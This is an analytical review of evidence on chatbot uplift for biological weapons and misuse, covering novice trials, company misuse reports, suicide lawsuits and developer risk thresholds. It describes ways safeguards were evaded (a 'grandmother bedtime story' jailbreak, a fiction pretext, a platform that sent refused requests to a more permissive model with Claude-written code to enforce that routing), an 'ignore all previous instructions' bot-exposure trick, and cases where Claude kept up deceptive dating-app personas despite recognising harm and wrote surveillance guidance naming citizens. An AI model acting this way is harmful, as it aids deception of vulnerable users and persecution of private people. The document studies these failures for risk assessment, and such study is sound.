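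The result on one broad test, Humanity's Last Exam, is poor evidence that a novice can improve on what a chatbot produces alone. Novices with chatbots scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best chatbot, but some participants had found the questions posted online in full, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

Chatbots gave no advantage on the long virology exercise, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the most important scientific paper, which left less for chatbots to add. About 15 people did the exercise, too few for a firm conclusion. If the explanation is right, how much a chatbot helps depends heavily on whether the user could have found a good source without it.

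### Whether the novices needed a jailbreak

The paper also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. This figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, not from a direct question. A language model searched the notes for complaints about safety filters or refusals and found none from 89.6% of the people in the chatbot condition. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another chatbot might not have mentioned it, and the suggested topics for the notes did not include safeguards. The percentages published alongside this one fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the figure may not count individual people.

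Most participants probably had no trouble because most of the tasks did not require a jailbreak. A biology student might ask why an experiment with a virus failed, and a chatbot that refused such questions would be of little use to laboratories. This supports the earlier point that much work with pathogens is ordinary biology. The chatbots might have refused an openly dangerous request. When the researchers gave the long virology exercise to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts.

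The participants were also not typical novices. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have known how to word requests so that a chatbot would not refuse them. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation than its earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of chatbots in biology. That goes further than their evidence, because they did not test requests from anyone trying to do harm or compare the models with versions without safeguards. The result does show that the safeguards don't block much of the useful help, and someone planning harm could get it without a jailbreak.

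They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere. The trial was not designed to compare the two. A vaccine researcher who received a deliberately wrong answer would also be worse off than one who received a refusal.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of chatbots in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

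The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used only low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The chatbots ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues do not mention switching off the models' refusal training, but refusals probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless. The chatbot group was therefore in much the same position as someone who had got past a company's filters without losing any time or accuracy. With the same participants, tasks and models, getting past the classifiers could hardly have helped more than the chatbots did in the trial.

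The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with chatbots and five without them completed all three. The table also gives the results for each task. Most of the percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio (95% interval) |
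|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

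The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The result for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it became significant (P = 0.025) when the analysis included only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The researchers tested only for a benefit from chatbots and did not adjust for the number of tasks, so the evidence is suggestive at best. People with chatbots also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

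After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the interval is wide enough to include both a loss and a large gain.

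Chatbots also seemed to help people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because a group that is ahead at the first step of a task will tend to stay ahead at the next. Still, people who get further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, which reduced the scope for bias.

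### Few successes and low statistical power

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Nine of the 153 participants, or about 6%, completed the core tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 90% would require about 430 people in each group, making the trial more than five times as large.

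The trial is strong evidence against the increase of 15 percentage points that the forecasters predicted, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points lower with chatbots to 6.9 points higher. That interval includes an increase of 5 points, so the headline result does not show that chatbots gave novices no help.

The successes also cast doubt on the common argument that long procedures are unlikely to be completed because they have so many steps. In Sharma and colleagues' simple model, each step succeeds or fails independently, so the chance of completing all of them shrinks quickly. In this trial, participants could attempt the virus only after successfully growing cells. If success with the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about four people would have completed all three tasks, but nine did. Some people were better at the work, or more persistent,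 and tended to succeed repeatedly.

Scores on a reasoning test support the same conclusion. A person who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells, slightly more than the apparent benefit of having chatbots. An average for all novices may therefore hide a few people who could make substantial progress with or without AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that chatbots helped stronger or weaker reasoners more, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

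### Hands-on skill and wrong information

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a sample free of contamination and recognising by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills by watching someone else. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Chatbots can examine photographs, but 40% of the participants who had access to chatbots never uploaded a photograph.

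A lack of hands-on skill can't fully explain the low success rates, however. Growing cells depends heavily on such skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which also requires choosing the right pieces and materials beforehand. The chatbots often suggested the wrong ones. People with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

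The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness when it tested models on designing small rings of DNA. Models could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete a whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. Developers may fix these errors fairly quickly, because they can test a design on a computer. If they do, a future trial could show more uplift even if novices are no better at laboratory work.

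The laboratory trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials without attracting attention. The researchers had simplified some of the tasks, and participants did each one separately, so they never had to use the product of one in the next. The 6.6% success rate with the internet alone therefore doesn't mean that about one novice in 15 could make a dangerous virus.

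On the other hand, participants faced limits that would not apply outside a trial. They could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. A determined person could spend much longer and find an experienced helper, who might help more than a chatbot.

### The UK institute's studies and developers' own trials

The UK institute has also studied novices on paper and in the laboratory. The odds ratio of 4.7 mentioned earlier, for non-experts writing a feasible protocol to recover a virus, has an interval from 2.8 to 7.9, so some benefit is very likely. The institute scores such protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing.

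Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* makes this result sound stronger than it is. It says that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The almost fivefold increase is in the odds, so the probability rose by less. The institute checked some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory to test its scoring, but it does not report that the novices carried out the protocols they had written.

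In separate internal studies, the institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a chatbot, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for a comparison group, so these studies don't show how much the chatbot contributed. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more motivated. In Hong's trial, however, heavier chatbot users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

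AI developers run uplift trials before releasing some models. Anthropic tested how well novices could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from the Claude 4 models. The improvement with Claude 4 was large enough to contribute to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The 2.5-fold score mentioned earlier comes from the Opus 4 trial and, like the UK result, measures only the quality of a document.

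Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. On a pass-or-fail task, a trial with five people in each group would give a statistically significant result only if one group had at least four more successes than the other. Graded scores make better use of a small sample, but one unusually able person can still change the average a lot. Hong and colleagues describe previous laboratory studies as rare and limited to small pilots with ten people or fewer, tests of short tasks, or both.

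A company may reasonably tighten its safeguards based on a small trial, because waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. But a small trial that finds no uplift is a much weaker reason to release a model without safeguards.

### Why the results on paper and in the laboratory differ

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers expressed their results. The 4.16 in Zhang's trial becomes about 3.5 (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3) when converted to a ratio of probabilities, assuming a starting rate of 5%. Hong's estimate for a typical laboratory task is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is still too large to attribute confidently to chance.

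The most obvious explanation is that a written test requires only the correct answer, so a novice who copies it from a chatbot scores the same as one who understands it. In a laboratory, a novice with the correct answer still has to interpret it, find the right materials and carry out each step well enough for the next one to work, and can fail at any of these.

The time allowed may also matter. Most of the questions in Zhang's trial had a 90-minute limit, which favours anything that finds information quickly. Hong's participants had eight weeks, long enough for the internet group to find a good video or learn from a failed attempt. If chatbots mainly save time, their advantage will shrink as the deadline gets longer. The chatbot group saved six days on growing cells, which fits this explanation, but showed no clear saving on the other tasks.

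The results also depend on how researchers measure success. A test that asks for many separate facts records small benefits, whereas Hong's main outcome counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. In the laboratory trial, people with chatbots also tended to do better on intermediate steps.

Both trials compared chatbots with the internet, which measures what chatbots add as a whole but not what a jailbreak adds. Measuring that would require comparing the success rates of people using a chatbot with its safeguards in place and people using the same chatbot after a jailbreak. The jailbreak would add little for ordinary laboratory questions that a safeguarded chatbot already answers. It could add more for dangerous details that a chatbot refuses to give, but researchers can't safely have novices act on them.

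### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026, although companies or governments may have run one privately. Hong's participants got GPT-5 in the fifth week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days, so they did most of their work with even older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They note that systems built for biology make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which were a serious weakness of the chatbots in their trial.

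Better answers will help novices only if they ask for them and can tell which ones to trust. In Zhang's trial, people using chatbots often scored lower than the chatbots did alone, so novices could gain more even if the models didn't improve. Practice might provide some of that gain. Hong's participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and the researchers expect people to improve as the tools become more familiar. Software agents that plan a project and check each step might also help, because they would depend less on the novice to ask the right question.

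## Records of real misuse in company reports, lawsuits and attacks

Records of real misuse include people who chose their own aims and, in some cases, acted on them. Experimental trials have to leave such people out. The records come from companies that caught users breaking the rules, families who sued, and police who searched an attacker's devices. A company can report only what it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. The claims in a lawsuit are one side's allegations until a court tests them. No single case shows what the person would have done without a chatbot.

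The records are more useful for learning how people got help from chatbots. Some users bypassed a safeguard, some used a product with no working safeguard against the harm in question, and others asked for things that no safeguard was designed to stop.

### Hundreds of ChatGPT users and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since OpenAI upgraded it the previous summer. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), users asked how to spread pathogens through the air, make a measles virus that resists the vaccine, and produce the poison ricin. Some received detailed instructions. Experts in biology and counterterrorism who reviewed the conversations called some answers "deadly accurate",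 and OpenAI employees reportedly thought a high-school biology student could follow them.

The experts' verdict is better evidence of correctness than most prompt experiments provide, but nobody tested whether a student could follow the instructions. Most of the novices in Hong's laboratory trial failed at the core tasks even with eight weeks and a chatbot.

"Hundreds" is also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Even 999 people would be fewer than two per million weekly users. That is somewhat reassuring about how common such questions are, but much less so about the risk from pathogens, because one capable person could be enough to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI may also have missed people who worded their questions more carefully.

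Most of these users' motives are unknown, and some may have been curious or testing the chatbot. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, describes a case that looks worse, in which a user got thorough guidance on making ricin and then reportedly said they wanted to kill their parents.

OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to. A ban stops further questions, but the user keeps the answers already given. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would make AI companies report evidence of dangerous threats, according to Digi.no.

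It is unclear how many of these users needed a jailbreak. In one case reported by Herald Business, ChatGPT refused to provide a napalm recipe, then complied when the user asked for it as a grandmother's bedtime story. The accounts of the ricin and measles answers mention no such trick, so ChatGPT may have answered without one. If so, the failure was in ordinary safety tuning, and stopping known jailbreaks would not have prevented it.

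An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, and that it evaluates every model before release. This does not establish how often earlier versions gave such answers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology at its release, but Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* notes that the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. The later GPT-5.6 models carry the High rating.

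### Five research projects in Anthropic's report

The most detailed public record of possible biological misuse is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five projects by working scientists without naming their countries or institutions. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so Leong's headline about attempts to build biological weapons overstates the evidence.

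| Project | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later editing of research documents, and code for the platform the researchers used | Blocked the original grant application; the platform then sent refused requests elsewhere |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the work off stronger models, while weaker ones helped |
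| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a tool for optimising them | Help with building both | Mostly did not intervene |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Research help and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have contributed to a vaccine but could also have made the virus more dangerous. The work was to be done at a military institute. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform disguised their location and used a service that kept no record of their conversations.

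The platform's developers had dealt with refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. A later version of the platform had an automated test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of that code because the developers presented it as a way to reduce over-refusals.

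Nobody had to jailbreak Claude in this case. Its biology classifier worked on the requests it received, but the platform sent the rest to another company. A researcher using such a service faces only the safeguards of its most permissive model. Anthropic also inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal, because Claude later edited research documents that described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

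The safeguards had a more visible effect in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly with analysis and planning. That is plausible, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had no comparison with what the researcher would have managed alone. It thinks the group probably had physical samples of the virus, which no chatbot can supply.

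The other three projects are harder for a classifier to judge because their stated purposes were beneficial or ambiguous. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening the virus by deleting a gene, but knowing which genes defeat the immune system is as useful to someone who wants the virus to keep that ability. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports, which is suspicious but may have an innocent explanation, such as commercial or official secrecy.

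Anthropic says its classifier mostly did not block the venom and toxin projects because the company designed it to keep novices from obtaining known weapons of mass killing. These users were trained scientists working on new molecules. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from countries where it is not offered. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and the classifier probably would not have blocked the work.

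Anthropic concludes that it needs evidence about who its users are, and favours giving only approved people access to its strongest biological capabilities. Its cases support this, though companies also have a commercial interest in shutting down unauthorised resellers. Anthropic also searched more widely, through 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the five cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

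### Nine influence operations and how far they spread

The same report describes nine influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how widely material has spread, from one (confined to a single community on one platform) to six.

| Operation | Scale of production or network | Reach |
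|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Category 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts | Campaign plans and material in six languages | Category 3 |
| Fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Category 3 |
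| French advertising agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Category 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Category 2 |
| Iranian exile opposition | Profiles, fake spokespeople and live conversations | Category 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Category 1 |
| Russian state-media staff | Articles and broadcast text | No category; from about 2,000 views of one post to text used on air |

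The amount of text an operation produced was a poor predictor of how many people it reached. The French agency published articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The operation in the Central African Republic reached many more people because it had a radio station. This supports Bengio and colleagues' earlier point that finding an audience is often harder than producing content.

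The low ratings may understate what these operations could have achieved. Anthropic often sees material while someone is preparing it, and it closed some operations before they could build an audience. Once material leaves Claude, the company depends on public traces and other platforms' data. The Malaysian platform's own records listed millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify them. Anthropic's account of the Emirati operation is also inconsistent. In a summary of trends, it mentions ghost-written testimony delivered at the UN Human Rights Council, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

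Reach is also an imperfect measure of the danger of unrest. A false rumour confined to one town's online group would rank in the lowest category, but its readers could all gather in one place that evening. The Bangladeshi operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, and the Malaysian platform targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty. Either could feed violence, though Anthropic does not report any riot or other violence resulting from the nine operations.

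Most of the work apparently went ahead without a jailbreak, because a request to rewrite an article or draft 50 posts looks like ordinary marketing. When Claude refused, some users changed the wording. Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants to provoke action against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Users of the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same goal.

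The same report describes a surveillance case in which a refusal failed more seriously. Claude declined to write a weekly report for Chinese security work aimed at suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as interrogation and close monitoring. The guidance could have harmed people through police action rather than by persuading readers.

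### Refusals, other models and old methods

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes unusually direct evidence of what happens without ChatGPT's help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

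The wider effort had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). If a chatbot refuses a request, an organisation of that size can use people or an open-weight model instead. A refusal might matter more to a lone agitator who has neither, but one case can't show how much.

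OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups that probably worked from China. One posted as ordinary Americans complaining that data centres had raised their electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found drew little or no engagement. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but it produced comments and images for the campaigns.

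Companies also choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI had reasons besides their reach to publicise these two. The first campaign attacked the data centres that OpenAI relies on, and accounts linked to the second spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. That doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes another case, in which accounts promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

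OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and late 2025. WPTV reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told reporters the networks mostly used "new tools to do the same old job". Most of the nine operations in Anthropic's report also used AI to produce familiar kinds of propaganda faster. Faster production can still matter. For example, one person in Bangladesh ran a fake newsroom with 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested stories in fixed batches.

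### Making a suspected bot break character

Jailbreaking can also help people exposed to propaganda. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS* that users can expose suspected bots by telling them to drop their instructions and do something unrelated. If an account that has been arguing about a war replies with a cake recipe, other readers can see that a program may be writing its posts.

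The practice targets the bot operator's instructions, not a safeguard against dangerous help. Day and colleagues call it a nonviolent way to calm conflict because it leaves the posts up and changes how people interpret them. Many hostile posts can look like a popular movement, and learning that they come from a machine could weaken that impression. The researchers point to a similar effect on the social network X, where location labels showed that some accounts posting about American politics were based abroad.

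Day and colleagues give only one example of the trick, an unverified screenshot of an account with a Russian flag that answered a request for a cupcake recipe. A person could have written the recipe as a joke. Day and colleagues acknowledge that newer bots may resist it, which could make readers wrongly trust an account that passed the test. They think the trick does little harm if the suspect turns out to be human, but being called a bot during an argument could make an angry person angrier.

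Anthropic's cases suggest a more basic limit on the method, which is that users can trick a model only if it reads their replies. In most of the influence operations, people or scripts used Claude to write material and then posted it elsewhere. The method would have been more likely to work on the Iranian exile operation, in which an AI agent impersonated a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. But the contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew, so they had little reason to try it.

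### False companions and fraud

A network of over 20 dating apps, which Anthropic traced to a studio in China, deceived people in live conversations on a larger scale. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 per person. The apps claimed that everyone was human and charged users to keep talking. About one profile in four belonged to a paid worker, who could make a video call when a user became suspicious.

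The safeguards almost never intervened. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the business behind it. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Ri and colleagues saw the same failure in their experiments.

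This case goes further than Gressel's trial with 22 volunteers, because the users were real customers and the deception ran on a commercial scale. Anthropic does not say how much money they lost or how many would have paid human chat workers just as readily. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that another operation, a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text, then pressed the men to make large payments.

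### Disputed safeguards in the suicide lawsuits

In lawsuits over suicide, the person who allegedly bypassed the safeguards is also the victim. The best-known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died that April. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that it told him he could get past a refusal by saying the request was for fiction.

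OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its court response in November 2025, it argued that he had broken its terms of use, including the rule against bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using the chatbot. Excerpts chosen by either side cannot establish how much the conversations contributed to his death.

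If the parents' account is right, he used a jailbreak in the technical sense, since a pretext got the model to give help it would otherwise have refused. But a teenager who accepts a chatbot's suggestion is very different from an attacker who spends hours looking for a weakness. Whoever is legally responsible, a safeguard gives a person in crisis little protection if the chatbot explains how to get around it.

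On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a public post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It gave the example of a chatbot that first refers a suicidal person to a helpline but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules. This matches the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured in simulated conversations.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of the son who killed her. These suits mainly allege that OpenAI made the chatbot too agreeable and too prone to prolong conversations. If that is true, better defences against jailbreaks would not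 have been enough to prevent these harms.

Reporting on OpenAI partly supports this allegation. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), changes meant to make ChatGPT more appealing also made it riskier for some users. In March 2025, the company's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing secrets of the universe. OpenAI later made the chatbot safer.

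Fortune (2026) reported in June that a group of US states was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users. The company said ChatGPT now gives minors and people in difficulty more protection and directs them to real-world help. Lawsuits can't show whether such changes work, because they cover only cases that ended badly and leave out people who closed the chat and called a friend.

### Attacks in which a chatbot played a part

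On 1 January 2025, a serving member of the US special forces shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded, injuring several people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already available online and had warned against illegal activity. Police did not describe a jailbreak, and given his special forces background, he may well have carried this out without ChatGPT.

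Four months later, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to court papers in the case against his alleged chemical supplier, the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. If the allegation is true, the supplier probably mattered more than any answer from a chatbot.

In the case closest to biological weapons, police in India arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to attack crowded places with a toxin made from beans. Inc., citing The Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. That shows at most that he used the chatbot, not that it gave him instructions, that he had to get past a refusal, or that the plot would have worked.

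Chat histories will turn up in more investigations simply because more people use chatbots, as happened with search histories. The Decoder mentions a recent study which found that terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them if necessary. To show uplift, investigators would need to identify an answer that the attacker acted on and could not easily have found elsewhere, and none of these three cases provides one.

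Chat histories can also contain warning signs of an attack. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

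## How elicited instructions bear on the risk of mass casualties and other large-scale harm

Nobody can run an experiment to measure how likely a chatbot is to contribute to an epidemic. To decide which models to release and how heavily to guard them, AI companies set thresholds of dangerous ability, test whether a model may have crossed one, and judge how much risk remains with safeguards in place. Some outside researchers instead ask experts to estimate the chance of a disaster directly.

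### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

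OpenAI calls its comparable level High and, as a precaution, has treated models as High in biology and chemistry since July 2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. Adding safeguards on that basis requires much less evidence than showing that the models can give such help.

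Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, and people with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only group's score, or 70%. The result was below the threshold, but the margin of error extended above it, so Anthropic called its stricter protection for Opus 4 precautionary. Every participant made critical errors, so even the better plans would probably have failed.

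Anthropic did not repeat this trial for the stronger Opus 4.6. It compares new models with Opus 4 on automated tests, and keeps the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stricter protection. This approach is cautious, but it does not show how much more the newer model would help. The company concedes that it is hard to infer from test results how much a model would help someone who works on a complex project for months.

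The higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make new weapons, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The version notes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) date the revision to May 2026 and present it as a better match for the threat. Anthropic's second risk report, in August, said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. A model could therefore have met the old threshold without meeting the new one. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a threshold is less useful as a commitment if the company can change it when its models get close.

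*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2. Its main criticism is that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside groups examine the model for some other dangers but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risk. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in a test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate its ability.

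### How safeguards enter the verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A threshold such as CB-1 describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can get the model to do it. Anthropic could therefore say in February that its best models might have passed CB-1 and still rate their contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

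The February argument starts from Anthropic's expectation that making a weapon would take months and that a novice would need dozens of answers from the model. Getting those answers past the classifiers would require a universal jailbreak that keeps working and leaves the model accurate. The company had predicted that publicly known jailbreaks of this quality would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. By February it had not heard of any since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025, although more than 100 hackers a month look for new ones, for which it pays up to $45,000.

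A project that takes months of work may not require months of conversation with a chatbot. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and Anthropic says it can't be confident either way. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a person may be stuck on only one or two points that a single answer could resolve. Even access on one day in ten would give a person 36 days a year, enough for many sessions if they are willing to wait.

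Anthropic also counted on jailbreaks making the answers worse, but Zhu's team found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 kept most of its accuracy on single questions and less of it on longer tasks. The lack of reported jailbreaks is also weak evidence that none exist, since a criminal would keep a good one secret. Anthropic admits that it can't tell whether its searches of private forums found nothing because nothing was there or it failed to get in. Testers privately found jailbreaks, which the company took longer to fix than it had hoped.

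From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This was the largest known gap in the classifiers' coverage, and it was unrelated to jailbreaks. The Next Web, citing the August document, reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, in many cases too loosely to stop even someone seeking a known weapon. Anthropic had a model search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

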